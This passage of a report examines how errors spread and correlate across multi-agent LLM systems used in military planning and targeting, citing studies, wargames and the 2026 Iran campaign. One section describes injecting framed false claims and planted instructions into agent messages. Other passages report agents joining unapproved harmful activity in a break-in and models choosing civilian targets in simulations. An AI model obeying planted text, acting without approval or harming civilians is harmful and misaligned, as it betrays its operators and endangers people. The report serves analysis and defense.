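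Errors are especially hard to catch when the message still looks normal. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately damaged messages between agents in more than 29,000 runs of web, software and office tasks. When a message was late or missing at the final handoff of evidence, every resulting failure they could classify came with an immediate sign of trouble. When the message arrived with part of its content gone, 76.2 percent of the failures came with no such sign. The handover summary on the warship is this kind of message, a complete sentence that has lost its qualifier.

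### One seeded error in six frameworks

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted one error, a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source, and tracked its spread through teams of three or four agents. They used six common frameworks: two chains, two teams with a central manager, and two groups in which every agent reads everything. They counted an agent as infected only if it repeated or relied on the notice without explicitly rejecting it.

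The error spread to every agent in five of the six frameworks and to an average of 89.2 percent of agents in the sixth, LangChain. Some teams included a reviewer, but that did not reliably stop the spread.

These figures are close to a worst case because Xie and colleagues put the notice in the first agent's standing instructions, which an agent has little reason to check. A wrong line in an order from higher headquarters is a better military comparison than a misread radar track.

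In the two teams with a manager, one built in CrewAI and the other in LangGraph, an error planted in the manager infected the whole team. When the error was planted in a worker instead, the average infection rate was only 15.9 percent in CrewAI and 9.7 percent in LangGraph.

Xie and colleagues also fitted a model borrowed from epidemiology. In each round, an agent can adopt the error from each infected agent whose messages it reads, with probability β, and an infected agent drops the error with probability δ. Unlike the chain model, this one allows for repeated exposure. With β at 0.37, the value fitted for a fully connected group, one infected neighbor gives a 37 percent chance of adoption and three give 75 percent, even though all three may be repeating the same original mistake. Intelligence analysts call this circular reporting, where one unconfirmed report comes back through several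 channels and looks like confirmation.

The model predicts early growth when βρ exceeds δ, where ρ measures how strongly the network's connections feed back into one another. For five agents, ρ is 4 in a fully connected group, 2 in a two-way hub with four workers, and 0 in a one-way chain. The model therefore never predicts early growth in a one-way chain, but an error can travel down a chain without feedback. A tracer codeword reached 92 percent of the agents in the chain used to fit the model. Xie and colleagues present the βρ test as a heuristic for early analysis, not as a calibrated predictor of risk.

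Late correction also left more work to redo. Agents had produced an average of 1.0 round of contaminated work when Xie and colleagues intervened at step two, and 3.9 rounds when they intervened at step six. That count would almost have to rise with delay, so it does not establish that agents resist a late correction more strongly.

### When does a hierarchy contain an error?

In a hierarchy, one agent can compare the other agents' work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 260 configurations with the same tools and computing budget, on six sets of tasks that included financial analysis, web research, software, and planning in the game Minecraft.

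| Design | How agents connect | Error amplification in traces | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | No other agents | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Independent | Agents work alone, and an aggregator joins their answers without comparing them | 17.2 | 37.0% |
| Decentralized | Every agent debates with every other | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Centralized | An orchestrator directs and checks the others | 4.4 | 46.3% |
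| Hybrid | An orchestrator, plus some direct links between subagents | 5.1 | 45.2% |

Kim and colleagues use the amplification factor to estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, so a factor of 17.2 does not mean 17 times as many wrong answers. They estimate that multi-agent systems fail only 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent, and the average success rates in the table suggest almost no increase in failures for the three designs in which agents communicate. In their statistical model, amplification had no significant effect of its own on success.

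The better evidence for hierarchy comes from particular kinds of error. Agents left out facts established earlier in 8.3 percent of cases under an orchestrator, compared with 24.1 percent when they worked independently. In the three designs where agents communicated, cross-checking cut factual errors by an average of 22.7 percent relative to a single agent. But in the Minecraft tasks, where each step depends on the last, success fell from 56.8 percent for a single agent to 28.2 percent with an orchestrator. Splitting a short sequence of steps among agents used much of the budget on messages.

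More communication between agents is not a safe substitute for an orchestrator, because any link that can carry a correction can also carry an error. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) notes that debate between agents does not consistently beat simple voting, and that communication makes their failures correlated.

Zhou and colleagues found a case in which a hierarchy gave no protection. A supervisor sent a task to a worker, received the evidence back, verified it and made the decision. With a damaged message, this team succeeded 3.2 percent of the time, compared with 3.3 percent for a chain. A third design, which they call "flat," kept the chain but also sent the worker's evidence directly to the agent making the final decision. It succeeded 53.0 percent of the time.

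The extra route explains nearly all of the difference. When a message disappeared at an earlier stage, before the worker had any evidence to send, the three designs differed by less than 0.7 percentage points. The main experiment also favored the flat design, because five of its six fault types affected the handoff that the extra route bypasses. The gap would be smaller if faults were spread evenly across the stages. Some tasks also required the agents to deliver supporting evidence, so a correct answer could still count as a failure.

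Agents can recover missing information by checking the source again, as well as by receiving it through a second route. In one group of website administration tasks, Zhou and colleagues removed an observation from 110 runs of the chain and the hierarchy. In 82 runs the agents later obtained another copy of the data, and 74 of those succeeded. All 28 runs without another copy failed. Changing the model helped far less than changing the connections. Switching to the flat design fixed between 19.3 and 27.0 percent of failed cases, while switching between the three models fixed between 0.2 and 4.5 percent. The models were fairly small or inexpensive, but even a much stronger model cannot use a report it never receives.

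A hierarchy can therefore contain a worker's error if the orchestrator has another way to check the answer. In the planning example, the orchestrator could compare the supply subagent's fuel estimate with the stock database and catch a bad estimate before it reaches the strike subagent.

The orchestrator becomes a single point of failure when it makes the error itself or when all evidence must pass through it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that an orchestrator's failure does more damage than a worker's, and that a hierarchy is worth its overhead only if the lead agent does not suppress critical evidence. If the orchestrator in the planning example wrongly recorded that the enemy reserve was two days away instead of one, all three subagents would receive the same figure and return plans that fit together. Comparing the plans would not reveal the error, and their agreement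 might reassure the commander. A subagent with access to the original intelligence report could notice the error and object.

The chart of who reports to whom may also not show how information moves. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) found that the type of failure varies with topology. Layered teams tend to lose facts on the way down. When agents share a blackboard, a store they all read and write, later agents reinterpret what earlier ones meant without anyone noticing. A common operating picture works much like a blackboard, so agents that never message one another can still pass on an error through it, even in a strict hierarchy.

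### False reports and planted text

An adversary can start the same process on purpose. It can supply a false fact, for example with a decoy or a false report, which has long worked on human staffs too, or it can plant text where an agent will read it. Richard and colleagues explain that a language model may treat retrieved text as an instruction as well as information. Software that checks a document's format would not detect a planted instruction.

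Xie and colleagues inserted false claims into messages between agents and found that presentation mattered more than content. Plainly stated claims rarely reached the final product, although they did in 46.7 percent of runs in one setting. When the same kind of claim was framed as authoritative or urgent, it got through in 76.7 to 100 percent of runs in five of the six frameworks. The exception was CrewAI, at 31.7 to 51.7 percent. CrewAI and LangGraph both have a central manager, but the framed claims got through in almost all LangGraph runs, so topology alone does not determine the outcome.

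Asking each agent to review its own message before sending it did little. Across three frameworks, the final product was free of the falsehood in only 0.8 to 19.2 percent of the runs with framed claims. An automated screen that flagged suspect claims but did not block them was hardly better than no defense, with 3.1 percent of runs ending without the falsehood, compared with 2.2 percent. As in the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, errors that were detected but not removed kept circulating.

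In the chain model, a catch rate measured on accidental errors can therefore be far too optimistic under attack. An adversary can choose where to insert an error and word it so that later agents are least likely to question it. The experiments may also understate the danger, because Xie and colleagues made only one insertion per run and did not let the attacker adapt.

Military networks have access controls and human analysts that these test systems lacked. Authentication would make it harder for an outsider to pose as a friendly unit, but it would not help with a genuine radar report of a decoy, which comes from the right sensor, in the right format, and describes what the sensor detected. That error can be caught only if an agent or officer still has a reason to check the report against a different kind of sensor.

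## Why do agents make the same mistakes at once?

On the warship, agents passed a wrong entry from one to the next. Agents can also make the same mistake without exchanging messages, because they share a model, a data source or something else that causes the same error in each. Such failures are correlated, meaning that several agents fail together more often than they would if their errors were independent. Correlated failure undermines redundancy, the practice of giving several agents the same question and trusting the answer they agree on.

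### What agents have in common

Suppose the task force from the planning example asks three agents whether the main bridge can carry heavy trucks. All three answer yes, but the bridge is too weak. The table lists five ways this could happen.

| What the agents share | How it could make all three wrong | Would models from different suppliers help? |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | All three run on one model, which misreads an abbreviation in the engineers' report | Yes, unless the other models have the same weakness |
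| Training data | Three companies trained their models on the same outdated engineering manual | Only if the companies' training data differ |
| Memory | An earlier agent's guess about the bridge sits in a store that all three read | No |
| Data feed | All three query one road database, which lists the wrong weight limit | No |
| Updates | Every agent gets a new model version overnight, and it confuses two units of weight | Yes, if the suppliers update on different days |

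Agents built on similar models can all fail on the same inputs, which Reid and colleagues call "monoculture collapse". An adversary can exploit this, since a decoy that fools one copy of a model will probably fool the others. Reid and colleagues also warn of conformity bias, in which agents reinforce one another's errors and reach a false consensus. Collecting the agents' answers before they can read one another's would prevent conformity, but it would not remove an error they all already had.

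Shared memory can also cause problems over time. Richard and colleagues point out that when agents draw on one memory, the whole system's behavior can change at once, and testers who watch the agents one by one may not see it. Richard and colleagues give no measurements of how often this happens.

In a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, hundreds of similar agents took part in harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few refused (Tieman and Markou, 2026, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*). The agents also coordinated with one another, so a shared model may be only part of the explanation.

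### Three agents and a vote

Suppose three agents each give the wrong answer to 10 percent of yes-or-no questions, and the system reports the majority answer. If the errors are independent, exactly two agents err in 2.7 percent of cases (3 × 0.1² × 0.9) and all three err in 0.1 percent (0.1³). The majority is then wrong 2.8 percent of the time, so voting removes nearly three-quarters of the errors.

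Suppose that, with probability 0.6, something common to all three agents determines their answers, so that they are all right or all wrong together. In the remaining cases they err independently. Each agent still errs 10 percent of the time, but the majority is wrong in 7.1 percent of cases (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2.8), compared with 2.8 percent if the agents always erred independently.

| | Independent errors | Shared draw 60% of the time |
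|---|---|---|
| Majority is wrong | 2.8% | 7.1% |
| All three are wrong | 0.1% | 6.0% |
| All three agree | 73.0% | 89.2% |
| Chance that a unanimous answer is wrong | 0.14% | 6.8% |

Unanimity can therefore mislead a commander, who sees the same message that three agents concur whether or not their errors are independent. A unanimous answer is wrong about once in 730 cases with independent errors, but about once in 15 with the shared draw. The shared draw also makes unanimous answers more common, so the system looks more certain even though its agreement is less reliable. With independent errors, 27 of every 28 wrong votes include a dissenting agent, which gives an officer a reason to check. With the shared draw, 85 percent of wrong votes are unanimous, so the officer usually gets no such warning.

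A formula from survey statistics expresses the loss as an effective number of independent agents:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of agents and r is the average correlation between two agents' errors, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means they always err together. In the example r is 0.6, so three agents are equivalent to 3 / 2.2, or 1.36, independent ones. More agents would add little, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which is 1.67 here.

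The effective number is a summary and does not give the error rate of a vote. In this example, even with a hundred agents, the majority would be wrong 6 percent of the time, because extra votes cannot correct an error that all the agents share.

### An old problem in missile software

Engineers met this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority output. The method's reliability depends on the versions failing independently. The classic test of that condition is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

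Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification to decide, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 test cases, then ran on a million random inputs. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) report in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* that the versions were individually very reliable, but two or more failed on the same input far more often than expected. Students who had not communicated with each other had made the same mistakes, mostly in a few difficult geometric calculations.

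Some proponents of N-version programming criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson say that it tested only whether failures were statistically independent. Correlated errors make a vote among programs less reliable than a calculation that assumes independence would predict, but the vote may still be more reliable than a single program.

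In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) reran the experiment with AI coding agents. They used the original specification with five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with 115 expected if their errors had been independent. The most common mistake was calculating the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them. Agents from different companies made this mistake, in all three languages.

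Voting cut the average number of failures from 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one program accounted for more than half of all the failures. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173, so much of the gain came from outvoting that program. Voting did not help when two members of a group had the same fault, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs. The programs from OpenAI's Codex had no failures, so a buyer who knew that in advance would have done better using only Codex than using a vote.

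*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes the 1986 result partly to programmers reading an ambiguous specification the same way. A military order is also a specification in ordinary language. Three agents could all take "secure the port" to mean holding the docks, when the commander also meant the channel ships use to reach them.

### How alike are language models' errors?

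In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the wrong answers of several hundred models. In a set of 71 models, when two models both missed a multiple-choice question, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. In a second set of 349 models, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

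Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, but models from different companies may not be distinct. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two.

Two models can make the same errors without having learned from the same text. Some wrong options are easy to mistake for the right one, and if the answer key is wrong, models that give the correct answer are all marked as making the same error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) lists similar training text, how the questions were constructed and faulty answer keys as possible causes of its results. Faulty keys would make the problem of shared errors look worse than it is.

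The same study shows why asking one model many times has limited value. Fifteen small models made rough numerical estimates. Repeated answers from one model scattered almost independently around that model's typical answer, so averaging them would cancel the scatter but not the model's typical error. A staff that asked one model for thirty fuel estimates could therefore get a stable average that was still wrong. The typical errors of different models were also strongly correlated, at 0.64 to 0.67 on the measures least affected by extreme values.

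In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the effective-number formula to a panel of nine models from seven families. The models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.18 independent judges. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time and its best member 71.8 percent. More elaborate ways of weighting the votes recovered little of the accuracy lost to correlated errors.

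When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time. Their agreement was informative, but if their errors had been independent, they would have been right 99.99 percent of the time. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and people disagreed about many of the sentences, so some of the models' shared "errors" may be defensible readings. The effective number for human annotators on this set was 5.79, which suggests that people also share errors, but less than these models did.

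Forecasting is closer to intelligence work. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for people. The comparison is rough because the human range comes from a different study. Some correlation is also unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, all sensible forecasters err in the same direction.

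An average correlation can understate how often every model fails at once. Chen (2026) examined this in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, using 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 missed the same 17 of 330 math problems, or 5.2 percent. This was about two and a half times the rate that a standard statistical model predicted from the correlations between pairs of language models. The count is small, and faulty answer keys could account for part of it.

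Chen's test of answer formats is more relevant to planning. For each of 79 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model chose the right answer. When Chen removed the options and asked for free-form answers to the same questions, there were 10 that every model got wrong. A panel of language models graded the free-form answers, so shared grading errors may have contributed to this result. Still, most staff work is free-form, so multiple-choice tests may understate how often every agent in a headquarters would miss the same point.

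### Do stronger models err more alike?

Kim, Garg and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, even across companies and architectures. This may be partly because strong models get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors are concentrated on trick questions and faulty answer keys, where any two models are likely to give the same answer. The models in that study are now old. The 2026 measurements show that newer models still fail together, but do not show whether the trend continues among the strongest current ones.

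A higher correlation does not necessarily mean more shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) use a formula in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* that separates the two effects. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, then both accept the same false claim at this rate:

shared error = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

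The first term is the overlap that chance would produce, and the second is the overlap that correlation adds. If two models each err 10 percent of the time with a correlation of 0.4, both are wrong in 4.6 percent of cases. If two better models each err 5 percent of the time with a correlation of 0.6, both are wrong in 3.1 percent of cases. But when one of the better models is wrong, the other is also wrong 62 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the weaker pair, so each is less useful as a check on the other.

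### Does the Six Sigma Agent solve the problem?

*The Six Sigma Agent*, by Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), argues for redundancy. The system splits work into small steps, gives each step to five inexpensive agents and takes the majority answer. If the vote is split, it adds agents, up to 13. Patel and colleagues claim that this cuts an error rate of 5 percent to 3.4 errors per million, a manufacturing standard called Six Sigma.

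The arithmetic assumes that agents err independently, which is the paper's first stated assumption. According to an appendix, the defect rates follow directly from the binomial formula, which also gives the 2.8 percent for three agents in the voting example. The headline figure therefore appears to be calculated, not counted from errors in a test, and the paper does not give the number of steps tested. The calculation is also slightly off, since the formula gives about 1 error per million for 13 agents, while 3.4 per million is the Six Sigma threshold.

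Patel and colleagues model correlated errors with the same shared-draw model as the voting example. They put the correlation between different model families at 0.08. Even at that low value, their formula gives an error rate of about 0.4 percent (0.08 × 5 percent), or 4,000 per million. They conclude that the design could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99, but they made an algebra error, and the formula they print gives one minus the tolerable correlation. The corrected limit for 13 agents is about 0.00005.

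At the correlation of 0.39 that Kohli measured, the same model gives an error rate of about 2 percent. That is a useful reduction from 5 percent, but it is still thousands of times the claimed rate. Other patterns of dependence with the same correlation would give somewhat different figures.

The Six Sigma Agent also relies on mistaken agents giving different wrong answers, so that no one wrong answer collects many votes. But *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a legal question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, even though at least one model had the right answer to 98.4 percent of the questions. The Six Sigma Agent adds agents only after a split vote, so it never rechecks a unanimous mistake.

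Developers may find it impractical to prove by testing that agents fail independently. Butler and Finelli of NASA conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independent failures at the extreme reliability life-critical software needs.

The Six Sigma design's practice of referring split votes to a human would carry over well to a headquarters. In one of the paper's cases, five agents split three to two on the severity of a security problem, which prompted a review. If agents give incompatible answers, at least one must be wrong, so a split is a sound reason to bring in an officer. A unanimous vote is a much weaker reason to leave the officer out, because the agents may all have made the same mistake.

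### Would different suppliers help?

Running the agents on models from different companies has a smaller measured effect on shared mistakes than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models within and across five families, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. The correlation between errors was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. Both models accepted the same false claim 8.9 percent of the time across families and 9.8 percent within them, but with a second type of classifier the rate was higher across families, at 8.9 percent compared with 8.4. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two models came from different families.

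Mixing models can also make results worse. Chen formed every group of three from 15 models and found that, on a hard set of questions, the majority vote scored an average of 10 percentage points below the group's best member. Two weaker models can outvote a stronger one. When Chen matched the models for quality, a mixed group of three beat three answers from the single best model by an average of 2.7 points. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 in the mixed group, compared with 0.80 for repeated answers from one model.

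Tieman and Markou suggest choosing models by how much their answers differ instead of by which company made them. To measure the difference, they take two models' answers to the same prompts and compress them both separately and together. If compressing them together saves little space, the two models write in different ways. Under majority vote, groups of five models chosen for this difference gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. The tests used exam-style questions, and the method remains untested on agents that use tools.

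A headquarters has to weigh this modest gain against several drawbacks. It must buy, secure and test every model. Emde and colleagues found that each model did best in a different framework, so a second supplier's model may also need its own software and instructions. Operators have to learn to recognize more kinds of mistakes. Commands that use different models may also receive incompatible plans for the same operation.

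Using models from different suppliers does not correct an error in a road database they all rely on. A more independent check of the bridge would use other evidence or another method, such as an engineer's inspection or a conventional load calculation from new measurements. Such a check could still fail, but a language model's misreading of the report would not affect it.

### What the Anthropic dispute shows

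Using several suppliers also lets work continue if one becomes unavailable. In February 2026, Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* reported that Claude was the only AI model available in the military's classified systems. A senior official told Axios it would be "an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle." According to Axios' *Pentagon takes first step toward blacklisting*, the Pentagon also asked Boeing and Lockheed Martin how much they relied on Claude.

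In March, Stanley said it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic products then used for operations in Iran. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that he was pursuing several language models as alternatives.

The dispute was about contract terms rather than wrong answers, but it put every function that ran on Claude at risk at once. Extra copies of Claude would not have reduced that risk. Some classified work still ran on Claude in September, so the episode shows how slowly a military can change suppliers, but not what would happen if a model suddenly became unavailable during an operation.

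Changing suppliers can also lead the people who use the system to make correlated mistakes. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* describes operators who had learned over months which of Claude's outputs to double-check. Kahn, a researcher who studies automation bias, warns in the article that people may keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model makes different ones. If a whole department changes models, all its experienced users have outdated habits at the same time.

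GenAI.mil now offers models from three suppliers, which gives the department some protection against losing one. A single headquarters benefits less if all its agents run on the same model, because they share that model's errors. A backup model also needs regular use with the unit's own data and tools, or it will be untested when the staff have to switch to it.

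## What can go wrong in targeting?

Targeting means choosing what to attack, matching each target with a weapon and judging the result. A strike on the wrong building cannot be undone, unlike a wrong fuel estimate, which a planner who finds it can correct the next day.

### The joint targeting cycle

American doctrine, in Joint Publication 3-60, divides targeting into six phases. They form a loop because the assessment at the end affects what the force attacks next. A staff often works on several phases at once.

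| Phase | What happens | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives and guidance | The commander states the aims and the limits on what forces may attack | An agent omits a limit when it turns the guidance into briefs for other agents |
| 2. Target development and prioritization | Analysts identify possible targets, establish what each one is and rank them | The record of a building's use is out of date |
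| 3. Capabilities analysis | Specialists match weapons to targets and estimate the damage, including harm to civilians | The weapon suits the target but not the weather, or the estimate assumes a busy street is empty |
| 4. Decision and force assignment | The commander approves targets, and the staff assigns units to them | The commander sees a ranked list without the doubts behind it |
| 5. Mission planning and execution | Units plan the strike, make final checks and carry it out | The situation changes after approval, and nobody reopens the decision |
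| 6. Assessment | Analysts judge whether the strike worked and whether to repeat it | The damage estimate reuses the error that led to the strike |

The failures in the table are inferences from how such systems work, not a count of real cases. The last one is the least obvious. Suppose the strike subagent in the planning example proposes attacking a site recorded as the enemy's fuel depot, but the enemy moved the fuel out last year and a food wholesaler now rents the sheds. After the strike, an assessment agent compares a new image with the outdated record, finds the roofs collapsed and reports the depot destroyed. The orchestrator then tells the planners that the enemy reserve is short of fuel. An analyst might question the report because the strike didn't produce the thick black smoke that burning fuel gives off.

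In public descriptions, language models and agents appear mainly in the second and third phases. CSIS cites a former chief technology officer for Maven, who said that language models can look for patterns over time in thousands of detections from image-recognition software. They can also help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action. In a Palantir example from March 2026, an agent received detections from drone sensors and recommended next steps. Maven also has an algorithm that proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons for a strike, but CSIS does not describe it as a language model.

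### Distinction and proportionality

The law of armed conflict applies throughout the cycle. The rule of distinction allows attackers to aim at combatants and military objectives, but never at civilians or civilian objects. The rule of proportionality prohibits even an attack on a military objective if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Attackers must also take feasible precautions, such as verifying that a target is what they think it is. The United States has not ratified the 1977 treaty that sets out these rules in detail, but it accepts distinction and proportionality as binding.

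Some objects have both military and civilian uses. The main bridge in the planning example carries army trucks, but it may also be on the only route to a hospital. Even if its military use makes it a lawful target, the commander still has to weigh the effect on the hospital.

Distinction depends on facts, so an incorrect record can lead to an attack on civilians even when everyone means to follow the rule. Proportionality also requires judgment. An agent can estimate how many people will be in a building at ten in the morning, but no formula can determine whether their deaths would be excessive. An estimate of "two expected civilian casualties" may also rest on an unstated assumption that the strike will happen at night.

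### The Red Lines simulations

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested how language models behave when they choose the targets. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 acted for nations in 90 simulated crises across three regions. Each crisis ran for many turns, and the agents chose from a set catalogue of actions. Drinkall used four measures:

- **Civilian target rate:** how often a model chose civilian objects.
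- **Dual-use target rate:** how often it chose objects with both civilian and military uses.
- **Mean simulated casualty value:** the average score for civilian harm across the strikes it chose.
- **Maximum simulated casualty value:** the score of its most harmful choice.

All three models chose civilian targets, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 percent. These rates match 5 and 20 out of 30 simulations, so they are probably the share of simulations with at least one strike on a civilian target. LLaMA 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90, with mean casualty values of 28.4 and 17.6 respectively.

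The models also accepted more harm as the crises went on, with the mean casualty value rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Testing each model with a single targeting question would miss this change, and a planning agent's work through a campaign resembles the later turns more than it resembles a single question.

Researchers can use a simulation like this to compare models under the same conditions and to find behavior that emerges over longer runs. They cannot use it to estimate the rate of unlawful strikes in a real headquarters, because officers and military lawyers review proposals there. The test required a catalogue that included civilian targets, and listing them may have made them seem acceptable to the models. Drinkall used off-the-shelf models and does not claim to predict how versions adapted for the military would behave. Scale AI had already adapted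 a Llama 3 model, Defense Llama, for military planning, and that training could have made the model's choices better or worse.

All three models are old, so their scores are a poor guide to how the models the Pentagon could buy today would behave. The nearly fourfold gap between two of the scores matters more, because it suggests that replacing the model in a planning system could change which strikes the system recommends.

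The study also doesn't cover civilian sites that are mislabeled as military ones. It tests whether an agent will choose a target that the simulation identifies as civilian. An agent that never chose such a target could still propose bombing a school if its database listed the school as a naval building.

### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has compared people with software in a series of wargames called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Teams of developers from industry and the Air Force get about two weeks to build a tool for one part of battle management, and military operators then use it in a simulated conflict. The Air Force has not named the companies, and it is unclear how many of the tools ran on language models.

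Its published results do not give a full count of unworkable machine plans for any round.

| Round | Task | Speed or output | Unworkable plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, spring 2025 | Work out what actions are possible against a target | Decisions seven times faster with the tools | No share published; errors "on par with human error" |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match a weapon to a target | 10 machine plans in about 8 seconds; 3 human plans in about 16 minutes | About 30% for one company's tool; no overall share |
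| DASH 3, September 2025 | Produce a full course of action | Machines under 1 minute; humans about 19 minutes | 3% for the best tool; 52% for human teams; no figures for the other tools |
| MASH, May 2026 | Do all three tasks in sequence | One officer reported five or six taskings in the time of one | No share published |
| DASH, July 2026 | Multi-domain battle management | No comparable figure | No share published |

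Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports that, in the first round, the staff produced three times as many valid solutions with the AI tools as without them. But they had already worked through a similar scenario without AI, so practice may account for some of the gain.

In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Maj. Gen. Robert Claude of the Space Force gave an example of a bad plan from the second round. He said a tool might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without taking cloud into account. The weapon appears to suit the target, so an operator needs to know both the sensor and the forecast to see the problem. Claude called the errors subtle and blamed the short development time, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster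 than humans can* (2025).

Other officials were more positive about the same round. Col. John Ohlund, who directs the program, said in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* that the software's error rate was on par with that of humans. He said that about 70 percent of one company's recommendations were valid, and that fixing one algorithm would have raised this above 90 percent. This is compatible with the general's account, because software can match the human error rate and still produce far more bad plans. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At 70 percent validity, about 90 solutions per problem would be invalid.

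An operator would not read all 300 plans, because the tools ranked them. The share of unworkable plans near the top of the list would therefore be a better measure of the risk than the overall share, but the Air Force has published neither figure for the group as a whole.

The machines did best in the third round. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force account, reports that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent for human teams. The organizers saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output. However, these figures compare the best of several tools with typical human performance. The conditions also favored the software, as Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). Most of the operators had trained for air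 operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. They had to absorb about 20 pages of unfamiliar documents and work under deliberate time pressure. The company that scored 97 percent had cleaned up all the data and rewritten the guidance so that its software could process it.

The result depended partly on that preparation. In a real campaign, reports arrive in mixed formats and contradict one another, and someone would have to keep converting them. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that producing courses of action was one of 13 steps toward an executable plan.

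The high score also does not show that developers had solved the cloud problem from the second round. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so the organizers introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand.

The May 2026 experiment, called MASH, came closest to a multi-agent system. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) describes an orchestrator that passed data among tools from different companies. One tool recommended actions against a target, the next ranked weapons for those actions, and the third added supporting forces. If each tool had a 97 percent chance of being right, and none corrected another's mistakes, the final plan would be right about 91 percent of the time. At 70 percent each, it would be right about 34 percent of the time. These percentages are illustrative because the experiment's data were still being analyzed when Ohlund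 spoke to DefenseScoop for *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management experiment*. He reported faster decisions and successful integration, but integrated tools can still pass wrong answers to one another.

The July round tested another source of error by changing the rules of engagement mid-scenario, according to Henley in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*. An agent working from a saved copy of the old rules could keep proposing strikes that the commander had just ruled out. The published account gives no results for that part of the test.

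### The 2026 Iran campaign

The United States began its air and missile campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, on February 28, 2026. In his May statement to Congress, Stanley credited Maven and a related data platform with enabling American forces to strike "upwards of 13,000 targets" within weeks. CSIS puts the first day's total at more than 1,000, ten times what was possible before Maven. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials as saying that the military used Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons.

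"Enabling" a strike could mean that software detected the target, ranked one that was already on a list, or only displayed it on a map. Stanley did not distinguish between these cases or give an error rate. He also said that the time needed fell from days to seconds for targeting and from weeks to hours for synchronizing it in Central Command's region. These figures may refer to different parts of the targeting cycle.

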